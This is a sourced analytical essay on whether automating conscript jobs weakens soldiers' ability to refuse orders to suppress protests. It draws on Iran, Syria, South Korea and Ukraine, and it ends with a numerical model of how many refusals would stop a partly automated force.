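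The shah left the country on 16 January. On 9 February, air force technicians at a base in eastern Tehran rose in support of Khomeini. The Imperial Guard attacked them, armed civilians joined the technicians, and fighting spread through the city. On 11 February the generals declared the army neutral and ordered the troops back to barracks, which ended the monarchy.

The mass desertions are evidence for the belief about conscripts. But the technicians who started the last fight were long-term specialists, and it was the generals who decided to stop fighting. The shah was also ill with cancer, hesitated to order killing on a larger scale and then left, so soldiers who deserted in January had good reason to think they were leaving a lost cause. A more ruthless ruler with the same conscripts might have kept more of them longer.

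### Iran after the revolution

The new rulers executed many of the shah's generals and kept the draft, but they did not rely on the old army. In 1979 they created the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards) to protect the new regime from the shah's supporters and armed opponents. The Guards run the Basij, a domestic militia that often recruits through the personal contacts of intelligence officials. Its members go through intense ideological and military training, partly to test their loyalty.

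The Guards do both of the jobs Dworschak describes. They are large enough to deter a coup by the regular army, and their Basij militia specialises in controlling the population. Some conscripts serve in the Guards and the police, so holding back the regular army doesn't keep every conscript away from protesters.

According to The Soufan Center's *Iran Protests Build Despite Regime Crackdown* (2026), Iran's regular army, the Artesh, refused to help suppress earlier uprisings, arguing that its job was to protect the nation and not any particular regime. The army's absence from the streets may therefore reflect both the ruler's distrust and its own commanders' reluctance, which probably reinforced each other.

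### The crackdown of January 2026

The protests began on 28 December 2025, when merchants in Tehran closed their shops over inflation and the falling rial. They quickly turned against the regime as a whole and reached all 31 provinces. The UK Home Office's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), which collects press and human rights reports, dates their peak to 8 January, the day the authorities cut off the internet and telephones. The worst killing took place that night and the next. Monitors at two American think tanks counted 22 protests on 11 January, seven on 13 January and none on 14 January, although the blackout hid many others.

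Estimates of the death toll range from 3,117, the government's figure, to 36,500. Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, has identified more than 4,200 victims, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic newspaper report *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران*. Of the deaths the group could date, 3,356, or 91 percent, occurred on 8 and 9 January. The Human Rights Activists News Agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January, including 5,858 protesters, and was still investigating another 17,091. The opposition broadcaster Iran International first reported at least 12,000 deaths, citing sources inside the state, and later reported the estimate of 36,500, which JINSA's *Iran Summary* (2026) repeats.

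The highest figures are the hardest to check. According to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission refused to give a total in its September 2026 report, but said it had "strong grounds to believe" that the real total was significantly higher than the government's. Even the government's figure exceeds the 2,781 deaths that the Iranian researcher Emadeddin Baghi counted for the whole revolution of 1978–79.

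Sources agree more about who did the shooting. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) draws on interviews with witnesses from smaller cities in eight provinces, who described snipers, heavy machine guns and orders to shoot to kill on the evening of 8 January. It concludes that the Guards and the Basij played the primary role, and Iran International's sources gave the same account. Both organisations oppose the crackdown, and a witness under fire at night may not know which force a gunman belongs to, so exactly how much of the killing each force did remains uncertain. But the account fits how the government had organised its forces for decades.

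Long War Journal's *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran’s nationwide movement defies containment* (2026) recounts that officials privately told The Telegraph that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was in closer contact with the Guards than with the army or police because he thought there was almost no risk of the Guards defecting. The army promised to protect infrastructure and public property under Khamenei's command, departing from its earlier neutrality. It guarded some sites, but its statement did not indicate that it would use its heavy weapons to clear the streets.

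### Reports of refusal

The Guards' own warnings cast doubt on Khamenei's reported confidence in them. On 9 January the Guards' intelligence organisation threatened "trial and decisive action" for any "defiance, desertion, or disobedience", and then deleted the passage. The Soufan Center cites reports that some Guards were balking at the use of massive force, and a statement of 10 January in which the Guards' intelligence organisation admitted to dealing with "possible acts of abandonment". These warnings are better evidence than most of the rumours, because the government had nothing to gain by publicising doubts about its best troops. But we can't tell from them how many men had refused, and a nervous commander might issue such a threat before anyone had.

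The individual accounts are less well supported. In Ynet's *Cracks behind the uniforms*, a member of the Guards, speaking through an intermediary, said that he had stopped reporting for work in January and that some of his relatives were among the wounded or missing. A police officer described colleagues close to psychological collapse, especially those with protesters in the family, and said a bonus of about $25 had not consoled them. Both men are anonymous, and the outlet is Israeli. If the accounts are true, they describe professionals with the same family ties that people usually attribute to conscripts. The report that Javid Khales was sentenced to death still comes from only one rights group.

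None of this amounted to a split in the security forces. *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, found few credible signs of high-level defection and little evidence that the government had needed special units of the Guards in addition to its ground forces and internal security troops.

Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guards for a group that campaigns for the fall of the Iranian regime, sees more strain. He argues in The Jewish Chronicle's *The Islamic Republic is preparing for civil war to cling to power* that the Guards had to bring in infantry whose main job is defence against foreign armies, and that the regime, by its own admission, still briefly lost control of Tehran, Mashhad and Shiraz. The two accounts agree that ground troops took part and mostly disagree about what that meant. His group's goal is a reason to discount his reading somewhat, but losing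 three of the country's largest cities for a night or two would be a serious failure for forces the state built to prevent that.

### Iran since February 2026

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Mojtaba Khamenei has since become supreme leader. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026) reports that he strengthened hardliners by appointing new top commanders in early August. In September the UN mission concluded that many of the state's violations in January were crimes against humanity, and it separately found possible US war crimes (*Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says*, The National, 2026). Between March and August the government executed at least 29 men after rushed trials connected with the protests.

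The war has tied down the infantry that helped in January. Aarabi says the Guards have responded by arming civilians from among the regime's most committed supporters, who make up less than a tenth of the population, and putting them on checkpoints and neighbourhood patrols. Militias from Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan have paraded in Iranian streets alongside the Guards. If Aarabi is right, the government was short of reliable men and looked for more outside the conscript army, even though it already had hundreds of thousands of regular soldiers in uniform.

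### Syria, 2011–24

Bashar al-Assad fought for thirteen years with an army he only partly trusted. Most of his conscripts were Sunni Muslims, like most Syrians. The Assads are Alawites, who make up about a tenth of the population but held most of the important commands and, by most estimates, a large majority of career officer posts. Alawites also dominated the units that protected the regime, above all the Republican Guard and the Fourth Armoured Division, where Assad's brother Maher was the leading commander.

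When protests spread in Syria in spring 2011, Assad sent his most reliable units first. Conscripts in other units stayed in barracks, often without leave, or were deployed under the watch of security agents. Deserters later told human rights investigators that these agents threatened to shoot anyone who held his fire. Once this supervision weakened, conscripts and junior officers deserted in large numbers, some joining the rebels and others going abroad.

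Yet the Syrian army's structure survived. Albrecht, in The Washington Post, contrasts it with Yemen's army, which split apart after whole units changed sides. The men who left the Syrian army were mostly subordinates, and they rarely brought a brigade with them. A ruler who has filled the top ranks of his army with loyalists can lose a great many privates and keep fighting.

A ruler can't rely on his loyal units alone indefinitely. Early in Syria's civil war, analysts estimated that Assad trusted only about a third of his army enough to send it on offensives. These units moved from city to city and took heavy losses. To hold the places they had won, the government raised local militias, brought in Hezbollah and other foreign fighters, and from 2015 depended on Russian air power. It also kept its remaining conscripts in service, including one intake that joined in 2010 and did not go home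 until 2018.

The conscripts whom Assad did not trust to shoot protesters manned checkpoints and quiet front lines, dull work that kept the elite units free. By 2024 their pay barely covered food, and many soldiers bribed their officers to let them stay at home, leaving some units with most of their soldiers absent.

On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked in north-west Syria, and Aleppo fell within three days. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50 percent raise for career soldiers but not for conscripts. It came too late to stop soldiers from taking off their uniforms and walking away. Thousands crossed into Iraq, and the rebels entered Damascus on 8 December. The Republican Guard and the Fourth Division did little to defend the capital.

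Assad's loyal units collapsed in the same eleven days as the conscripts, so the conscripts' resentment probably doesn't explain the collapse by itself. Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, so everyone could see that no help was coming. The army was also facing an armed offensive, which gives soldiers much stronger reasons to desert than an unarmed crowd does. Stacking seems to have kept Assad's officers loyal only for as long as they thought he could win.

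### Replacing conscripts who never meet the crowd

Replacing conscripts with machines in states like Iran would remove less of a check on dictators than people often fear. Conscripts might refuse to fire on a crowd, but these governments already keep most of them away from protesters. If machines had replaced every conscript in Iran's regular army before December 2025, the killing of 8 and 9 January would probably have gone much the same way, because those conscripts were not the ones shooting.

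That conclusion depends on unrest being short or local. A parallel force is small compared with the population, and simultaneous protests in many cities spread it thin. A ruler with 60,000 fully trusted men working in three shifts would have 20,000 on duty at any time, or 2,000 per city if protests broke out in ten cities. In mid-January Long War Journal reported protests in 185 Iranian cities. Across that many cities, the same ruler would have about 108 men for each, or 54 if half of those on duty were guarding ministries, prisons and power stations.

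At that point the ruler needs his conscripts, and any reluctance they have starts to matter. But he may not have to send them to face the crowd. If conscripts take over the guard posts, the number of trusted men on the streets doubles, and a conscript outside a power station has little reason to refuse orders. The Artesh did roughly this in January, when it guarded some sites. Machines that could guard such sites would help the ruler in the same way, without the risk that the guards might one day let the protesters in.

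Duration matters as much as geography. The Iranian crackdown broke the protests within about a week, before exhaustion became a problem for the Guards. The shah's soldiers stood in the streets for five months, and Assad's elite units fought for years. A movement that can keep going for months in many places is the most likely to force a ruler to use soldiers he doesn't trust, so it would lose the most if he no longer needed those soldiers.

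Even then, conscripts are only one of the reserves a ruler can call on. Assad turned to foreign fighters and local militias, and Iran's government appears to be doing the same. Bahrain called in troops from neighbouring states. A ruler without such allies, or with few committed supporters, needs his conscripts more, so his opponents would have more to fear from machines that could take over the conscripts' guard duty.

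## The jobs conscripts do and the machines taking them over

Armies have begun to hand several conscript jobs to machines, including guard duty. Because conscripts leave after a year or two, armies give them work they can learn in a few weeks. Such work can still be hard to automate, so machines will not necessarily replace conscripts first. A camera can watch a fence all night, but cooking for a battalion or holding a line against a shoving crowd still takes people. Conscripts' jobs also differ in how often they bring soldiers face to face with protesters.

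| Job | Most advanced use of machines by late 2026 | Contact with protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Watching borders | Cameras and sensors, in service in South Korea | Almost none |
| Carrying supplies and wounded soldiers | Ground robots and aerial drones, in service in Ukraine | None |
| Cooking | A few kitchen robots | None |
| Driving | Very little on ordinary roads | Low, though drivers bring troops to protests |
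| Guarding bases and depots | Cameras, with people at the gate | Low, unless a crowd attacks the site |
| Checkpoints | Cameras that read faces and number plates, with armed people beside them | High |
| Cordons | Drones that watch and broadcast | High |
| Riot lines | Drones that drop tear gas, in rare use | High |

Machines have gone furthest in the jobs that keep a soldier away from crowds.

### Kitchens, lorries and gates

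When armies take conscripts out of support jobs, they often hire civilians to do the work. The US Army did this in its kitchens as the draft ended in the early 1970s. South Korea's army installed frying and stir-frying robots in a training-centre kitchen in 2023, but people still have to prepare the ingredients, load the machines and clean up.

Lorry drivers have also kept their jobs, even in Ukraine. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how large lorries bring supplies to distribution points in the rear. From there, soldiers move them forward by pickup, then by motorcycle or all-terrain vehicle, and finally on their own backs. Ground robots have taken over part of the last stretch, where ordinary vehicles are too easy for Russian drones to hit.

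South Korea wants private companies to guard its rear bases. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea looks to outsource military base security to private firms* reports that the defence ministry will start with a pilot programme and aims to finish by 2040. The guards would check people and vehicles at the gate and watch the cameras. Yang Uk, a defence researcher, objects that the guards would need classified information about who works on the base, and an opposition lawmaker fears that North Korean spies would apply for the jobs.

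A private guard lives at home and can resign. In an uprising he may have closer ties to the crowd than a conscript confined to barracks, so a government that hires a private company to guard its gates does not necessarily get more reliable guards.

### South Korea's missing conscripts

South Korea has about as strong a reason to automate as any country, because its supply of young men is shrinking. A Korean press report, 송 (2026), *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*, gives the defence ministry's figures for 20-year-old men available for service. There were 332,000 in 2019 and 257,000 in 2022, and the ministry expects 120,000 in 2043. That forecast is firmer than most because the men who will turn 20 in 2043 have already been born.

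South Korea's armed forces shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in mid-2025, according to Spider's Web's *Usuwają tysiące żołnierzy z granicy. Ich miejsce zajmą maszyny* (2026). The government had planned to cut the force to 500,000, but the further decline came much sooner than expected. Yi's *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (2026) reports that in 2023 a defence research institute forecast that the force would not fall to 450,000 until 2033.

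The government's plan for 2040 is to have 350,000 active troops, supported by 150,000 civilians and others, and to reduce conscripts from 60 to 37 percent of the active force. The number of conscripts would fall from about 270,000 to 130,000. The number of career soldiers would rise from about 180,000 to 220,000, even though the army as a whole would shrink.

The birth rate would force most of the cut in conscripts anyway. To keep 130,000 conscripts in uniform for 18 months each, the army needs about 87,000 recruits a year, which is 72 percent of the 120,000 men who will turn 20 in 2043. Some of the remaining men will fail the medical examination or become sergeants and officers.

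President Lee Jae Myung has proposed that men choose between serving ten months as a conscript and 36 months as a better-paid sergeant. Keeping 130,000 conscripts on ten-month terms would take 156,000 recruits a year, more than the country will have. This may be one reason the ministry is reluctant to shorten service.

Recruiting 40,000 more career soldiers could be harder than managing without 140,000 conscripts. Lee Il-woo of the Korea Defense Network told Yi that few people already apply for short-term sergeant posts, because many young men would rather start a civilian job than accept a junior sergeant's pay and restrictions. *Should women serve?* (Park, 2026) reports that lawmakers also revived the idea of drafting women in October 2026.

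### Cameras on the northern frontier

Conscripts have long done most of the guard duty at South Korea's general outposts, a chain of guarded positions along the border with North Korea. The defence ministry wants to cut the guard force there from 22,000 to about 6,000 by 2040. The Army explained the steps to parliament in October 2026, according to 오 (2026), in *육군, 군단별 'GOP 경비여단' 만든다… 경계병력 2만2000명→6000명*. Units dedicated to guard duty will take over the line, starting with two divisions in October 2027. The Army aims to finish an AI system for directing the guard by 2033, and to add walking robots, reconnaissance drones and remotely operated guns.

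In this design, software detects movement, classifies what it finds and alerts an operator, and mobile troops respond. Spider's Web points out that soldiers would still command, patrol, maintain the equipment and decide what to do in unclear situations.

The headline figure overstates how many soldiers the plan removes. The Korea Herald's *Defense chief calls for military overhaul amid demographic cliff, changing warfare* reports Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back as saying that the army would keep more than 16,000 troops behind the line for rapid deployment. With the 6,000 on the line, that adds up to the present 22,000. The Army also plans to create a new infantry battalion for each frontline brigade. The cameras therefore mostly let the army move soldiers from the fence to the reserve, and the army is shrinking because of the shortage of recruits.

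South Korea's earlier automated system had 2,749 faults and errors between September 2015 and August 2020, about 1.5 a day, according to Yang, in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found in 2020 that each company's outpost had a false alarm every four and a half minutes on average. Birds and strong wind were enough to cause one. That is 320 false alarms a day, and spending a minute checking each would take one soldier more than five hours.

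The Joint Chiefs carried out that study to justify buying a replacement, so they had a reason to make the old system look bad. But the system also failed in November 2020, when a North Korean defector got over the fence on the eastern front. Yang's *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* describes that failure. It also reports a lawmaker's claim that military investigators had found hidden code for stealing secrets in coastal surveillance cameras from a Chinese company.

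Robots on the frontier are still at an early stage. Soldiers of the 5th Infantry Division patrolled with a four-legged robot in December 2025. In October 2026 the army sent drones, an unmanned vehicle and robot dogs through a smoke screen ahead of its infantry, but this was a demonstration of how it hopes to fight in 2040 (The Straits Times, *Robots first, soldiers follow*, 2026).

### Ground robots in Ukraine

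Ukraine offers the best evidence of machines doing soldiers' work at scale. DELTA, the army's battlefield software, recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). The August figure is about 800 a day on a front more than 1,000 kilometres long, so men and aerial drones must still carry a great deal.

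Some of the growth could come from better record-keeping. Units earn points for robot missions and exchange them for drones and other equipment, according to *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026), so they have a reason to log every trip and perhaps to overcount. But the number of units using the robots rose from 117 to 230 in the first months of 2026. The defence ministry signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots by late August, almost twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). Even if the mission counts are too high, the robots are clearly in regular service.

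Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. The brigade says robots now do all its evacuations of dead and wounded soldiers from the battlefield.

Armed robots need more upkeep than the famous examples suggest. Ukrainian officers cited in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) say a remote-controlled vehicle with a machine gun held a frontline position for 45 days in late 2025 without any soldiers beside it. But it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times. Kirichenko thinks drones can't replace infantry.

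Ukraine hasn't used the robots to send soldiers home. The army is short of men, and many of those whose work the robots do are conscripts with no fixed end to their wartime service. Colonel Viktor Torkotiuk, whose special operations unit uses ground robots, said they free forces "for active operations and offensive actions", according to LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026). A soldier who no longer carries ammunition may therefore be given a more dangerous job.

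### Machines in front of crowds

Police already use drones routinely to watch protests. The Los Angeles police launched them at least 31 times over a demonstration against immigration raids in January 2026, and 32 times over a rally against President Trump in March, according to flight data in IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests* (2026). The head of the company that makes the drones has shown two operators controlling eight at once. In May 2026, Singapore's police, who include conscripts, began regular patrols by drones with cameras, searchlights and loudspeakers, and were still testing an unmanned boat, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Unmanned, but never without a human touch* (2026).

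China is piloting robots for traffic duty. Their maker says nearly 50 of them direct traffic and warn riders without helmets in about eight cities, but Reuters could not verify the company's claims about their success. The robots have no guns and no power to arrest, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026).

Using machines to apply force to a crowd is much rarer. On 15 August 2026 police in the Indian city of Chandigarh used a drone to drop tear gas on marchers, some of whom had swords and were trying to break through barricades. A clamp on the drone held the grenade with its pin already out, and the grenade burst about four seconds after the clamp opened. An operator flew the drone from a safe spot with a clear view. Police said they had copied the idea from the neighbouring state of Haryana, where officers used it against farmers in February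 2024. Hindustan Times' *Faced with swords, Chandigarh police use drones to drop tear gas shells* reports that officers still threw most of that day's 100 shells by hand. Eight officers were injured, so many police were still close enough to the crowd to be hit by stones.

Israel has come closer to automating a post where conscripts face protesters. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the army had mounted remote-controlled guns above the al-Aroub refugee camp in the West Bank, and that they fired tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at Palestinian protesters. The army put a similar device at a checkpoint in Hebron. Software helps keep the gun on a moving target, but a soldier chooses when to fire. He does this from a distance, where protesters can't hit him with stones or try to win him over.

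Chinese companies are selling machines that could go further. One firm says it has sold a net-firing robot dog to 30 Chinese cities and that police have used it at major public events, according to The Straits Times' *How to catch a baddie*. The article does not mention its use against protesters. Another company showed a riot-control robot dog at a police equipment fair in May 2025, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, but that is not evidence that any force uses it.

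The most ambitious plan, which exists only on paper, comes from researchers at the engineering university of China's People's Armed Police, the force responsible for internal security. In their scenario, drones, unmanned armoured vehicles and robot dogs put down a riot with no police officer or soldier on the scene. The machines block the roads, identify the agitators, cut the crowd off from the internet and arrest people with nets and stun guns. Human supervisors off site set ethical limits but do not give tactical orders.

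A Beijing expert cited in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *중국에서 드론·로봇개 활용한 ‘무인 시위진압’ 시나리오 공개* warns that drones and robot dogs used to suppress protests could misidentify innocent people and that hackers could target them. Distinguishing a violent agitator from a panicking bystander in a dense crowd is an unsolved problem, according to Il Giornale's *Zero contatto fisico*.

The scenario does show what part of the force would like to have. It is set in a thinly disguised Taipei after unification with Taiwan, where Chinese troops could expect a hostile population. Machines that don't depend on local sympathy would be especially useful there.

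In the United States, campaigners want to ban police from arming drones and robots. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) sets out what a ban should contain.

None of these systems has replaced a riot line. South Korea replaced its conscripts on riot duty with career police officers, under a plan that called for fewer than 8,000 new officers in place of about 26,000 conscripts. A government can therefore, without any robots, stop using conscripts to confront protesters.

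### What it costs to replace a cheap soldier

Conscripts seem an odd choice for automation because they cost the budget so little. A machine saves a government money only if its yearly cost, plus the pay of its operators, is less than the cost of the conscripts it replaces:

machine + (operators × salary) < conscripts × cost of each

Suppose a surveillance system replaces ten conscripts and needs two sergeants to run it. To use invented figures, a poor country's government might spend $1,000 a year to keep each conscript and $5,000 to pay each sergeant. Either group would cost $10,000 a year, so the government would save nothing even if the machine were free.

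Suppose a machine and two staff sergeants could replace ten conscripts in South Korea, and each conscript costs 20 million won a year, including food and housing. The ten conscripts would cost 200 million won. The government wants to raise a new staff sergeant's pay to 40 million won by 2029, according to Segye Ilbo's *하사 1호봉 연봉 4000만원으로 올린다* (2026), so two sergeants would cost 80 million. The machine would save money if it cost less than 120 million won a year, or about $80,000.

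The difference comes mostly from what the two countries pay their conscripts. South Korea raised a conscript sergeant's pay from 216,000 won a month in 2017 to 1.5 million in 2025. Elections had a lot to do with this, since conscripts and their parents vote. A ruler who doesn't have to win votes can keep paying conscripts almost nothing, and he doesn't have to make up the wages they could have earned as civilians.

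Payments for casualties can make robots cheaper than soldiers, even for a government that cares only about money. The Ukrainian defence ministry said that units had received 1,028 ground robots worth 487 million hryvnias through one of its online marketplaces, or about 474,000 hryvnias (roughly $11,000) each. Ukraine pays 15 million hryvnias to the family of a soldier killed in the war, about the price of 32 robots. Bidochko tells of a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces and the terrain destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive. At the average price, the six lost robots cost less than a fifth of what the state would have paid his family had he died.

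But soldiers seldom die guarding warehouses in peacetime, staffing checkpoints or policing protests, so fear of casualties gives armies much less reason to automate these jobs than front-line ones. Police commanders do worry about injuries, and in Chandigarh they gave officers' safety as the reason for using the drone.

Falling birth rates also affect some countries' armies more than others. South Korea will have too few recruits however little it pays them. Egypt has a young and growing population, so its army could keep drafting men cheaply for decades. The pressure to replace conscripts is therefore strongest in rich democracies, where governments seldom order soldiers to shoot protesters, and weakest in many of the states where replacing conscripts would matter most.

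That could change as machines get cheaper. Chinese police robots are already going abroad, and the maker of the net-firing robot dog says it exports to more than 20 countries. A ruler who fears his conscripts might also buy machines even if they lose money, just as many rulers pay for a separate guard corps.

### Whether skilled soldiers go first

Software may replace some professional soldiers sooner than it replaces the conscripts who carry ammunition. Intelligence analysts read reports, compare images and write summaries, and automating that work doesn't require robots. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that, in exercises with the Maven software, about 20 people in a US Army corps had nearly matched the targeting work done by some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would be large.

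Staff work may shrink in the same way. Ukrainian officers told journalists that ground robots had cut paperwork, because a commander with a shared live picture of the battlefield could coordinate units without waiting for approval up and down the hierarchy. Officers and sergeants do most staff work.

Piloting is a more mixed case. A US MQ-9 Reaper drone has a basic crew of two, a pilot and a person who operates its sensors and weapons, but it also needs ground stations, satellite links and maintenance staff. The US Marine Corps has created a squadron just to maintain large drones. 송 (2026) uses these examples in *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다* to argue that unmanned systems change what soldiers do more than they reduce the number of soldiers. South Korea's plan is consistent with this, since it calls for about 30 times its present drone force and 50,000 sergeants with technical skills.

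The army may fail to find those sergeants, because South Korean industry was already short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024 and companies can usually pay more. If it does fail, it would have a reason to automate technicians' work, or to make its machines simple enough for a conscript to run after brief training. It is already preparing for the second option. A programme with the slogan "500,000 drone warriors" aims to teach everyone in the forces, including conscripts, to fly basic drones, and the army planned to distribute 11,265 training drones in 2026.

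So the professional core could lose analysts and staff officers while conscripts stay on as carriers, guards and operators. Conscripts would then make up a larger share of the army than they do today, the opposite of what South Korea plans. Countries where conscripts are cheap also have a financial reason to automate this way, because replacing a well-paid analyst with software saves far more than replacing a conscript with a robot.

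### Which conscripts the machines remove

Machines are taking over the conscript jobs of watching frontiers and carrying supplies under fire. Neither job brings soldiers near protesters. Riot lines, cordons and checkpoints still need people, partly because a crowd can surround, block or overturn a machine and partly because somebody has to make arrests. Drones give the people doing this work a better view and a safer way to fire tear gas.

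Automation could at first make more conscripts available for use against protests. South Korea's plan would keep thousands of soldiers in reserve instead of guarding a fence, and a government could send some of them to a city if the police lost control. But it would not have to use conscripts. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, most of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly came from special forces units made up of career soldiers.

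For a ruler who distrusts his conscripts, automating guard duty would matter more, because it would free trusted troops for the streets. Iran's regular army freed such troops in January 2026 by guarding some sites. But South Korea's false alarms suggest he would still need some men near each site.

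## How many refusals it would take to stop a partly automated force

Much of the worry about replacing soldiers with machines rests on the claim that a machine never refuses an order. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets without a person deciding. It warned that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to shoot their own people, whereas robots "would have to follow orders no matter how inhumane they were." Tom Malinowski, then Human Rights Watch's Washington director, wrote that a dictator with such weapons would have "an army that will never refuse an order." He gave Hosni Mubarak as one example of a ruler whose troops would not fire, but Mubarak's army may never have been ordered to.

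Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. The forces may overthrow it, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the people they come from, and organisations and individuals within the forces can refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both restraints. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that a dictator could build an army and police force of drones and robots that follow orders "with total loyalty", and would then depend on fewer supporters. Roff (2016), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, points out that a ruler doesn't have to offer a machine pay or status to keep it loyal.

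All of these writers have in mind machines that work largely on their own. Today's machines need people to direct, supply and repair them, like the armed vehicle in Ukraine that needed a visit every 48 hours. So for some time, perhaps a long time, a ruler who automates will have many machines and fewer people who can refuse. Whether he is safer depends on how many of those people would have to refuse before the force stopped working.

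### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a ruler needs the work of 60,000 people to keep control during an uprising. He has 70,000 conscripts and 30,000 professionals, and each of them does one person's work. His force therefore fails once more than 40,000 people refuse, whether they are conscripts or professionals.

Now the ruler replaces the conscripts with machines that do the work of 70,000 people. Ten thousand of the professionals become operators, whose labour goes into running the machines, and the other 20,000 serve as before. The force can do the work of 90,000 people, 70,000 from the machines and 20,000 from the soldiers, so the ruler can now spare the work of 30,000.

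If refusals are spread evenly among the professionals, the force fails when more than a third of them, or 10,000 people, refuse. If only operators refuse, about 4,300 are enough, because each operator keeps running machines that do the work of seven people (30,000 / 7 ≈ 4,286). If only the other soldiers refuse, the force never fails, because the machines alone do more work than the ruler needs.

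So stopping the automated force takes between about a ninth and a quarter as many refusals as stopping the mixed army. But the 40,000 in the mixed army could all be young men who never chose to serve, while the 10,000 or 4,300 in the automated force would have to be people the ruler's officers recruited, promoted and kept. An opposition movement would probably find each of them harder to persuade.

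The example counts refusals at a single moment. It doesn't account for soldiers watching each other, or for the sudden tipping that *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (Aguilar-Velázquez, Boyer and Boyer, 2025) includes in its model of an uprising.

### Two sets of refusal rates

To see which effect is stronger, we have to assume how often each kind of soldier refuses.

| Who refuses | Work left in the mixed force | Work left in the automated force |
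|---|---|---|
| 60% of conscripts, 10% of professionals | 55,000 (fails) | 81,000 (holds) |
| 35% of everyone | 65,000 (holds) | 58,500 (fails) |

If 60 percent of conscripts refuse, 28,000 conscripts and 27,000 professionals still serve, which leaves the ruler 5,000 short. Once machines have replaced the conscripts, he loses only 9,000 of 90,000 and survives easily, the outcome Human Rights Watch feared.

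When 35 percent of the people in each force refuse, the results reverse. The mixed force keeps operating because it loses 35,000 people, fewer than the 40,000 it can do without. The automated force stops because it loses work equal to that of 31,500 people, which is above its limit of 30,000.

Two formulas cover every other combination. Let *c* be the share of conscripts who refuse and *p* the share of professionals, including operators. The mixed force fails when

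0.7*c* + 0.3*p* > 0.4

and the automated force fails when

*p* > 1/3

The conscripts' rate has dropped out of the second formula. After automation, it makes no difference how reluctant they would have been.

If conscripts and professionals refuse at the same rate, automation changes the outcome only when that rate is between 33 and 40 percent. In that range it hurts the ruler, because the partly automated force fails while the mixed force of conscripts and professionals holds. Automation helps the ruler only if conscripts refuse much more often than professionals. If a tenth of the professionals refuse, the mixed force fails only when more than 53 percent of the conscripts do. The cross-national studies found no good evidence that conscripts are more restrained than professionals once a ruler has sent them out, let alone five times as likely to refuse. More than half of Petrograd's conscripts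 did mutiny in 1917, but mostly once the mutiny was winning.

### Changing the number of operators

Nobody knows how many operators such a force would need. Throughout the table, machines do the work of 70,000 people alongside 30,000 professionals, and the number of those professionals who run the machines varies.

| Operators | Work the whole force can do | Refusals needed if only operators refuse | Share of operators | Share of all professionals, if refusals are spread evenly |
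|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98,000 | about 1,100 | 54% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 95,000 | 2,500 | 50% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | about 4,300 | 43% | 33% |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | about 5,700 | 29% | 25% |
| 30,000 | 70,000 | about 4,300 | 14% | 14% |

Better machines let a ruler use fewer operators, as in the higher rows of the table. With 2,000 operators, only about 1,100 refusals could stop the force. But that is more than half of the operators, and a ruler choosing 2,000 operators from 30,000 professionals can pick the most devoted fifteenth.

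At the bottom of the table, the machines take so many people to run that the ruler has almost no one to spare, and one professional in seven can stop the force by refusing. A government that bought crude machines and sent its conscripts home too early could be in this position. It would have been safer keeping the conscripts, unless it expected more than about half of them to refuse.

### Which results depend on the assumed capacities

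With a tenth of the professionals refusing, the automated force would keep the ruler in power even if the machines could do the work of only 47,000 people, two-thirds of what the example assumes.

The partly automated force fails when 35 percent of everyone refuses, but it would not fail if the machines did the work of 72,400 people, about 3 percent more than I assumed. If they did the work of 80,000, the two forces would be equally strong and would fail at the same rate of refusal. The danger to the ruler in this case comes from my choice of a slightly weaker force, and a cautious ruler could avoid it by buying a few more machines.

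The number of refusals needed to stop a force also depends on how much work the ruler needs done. If protests spread to many cities and he needs the work of 80,000 people, the mixed force fails when a fifth refuse, and the automated one fails when a ninth of the professionals, or about 1,400 operators, refuse. A movement that can protest in many places at once therefore needs fewer refusals from either force.

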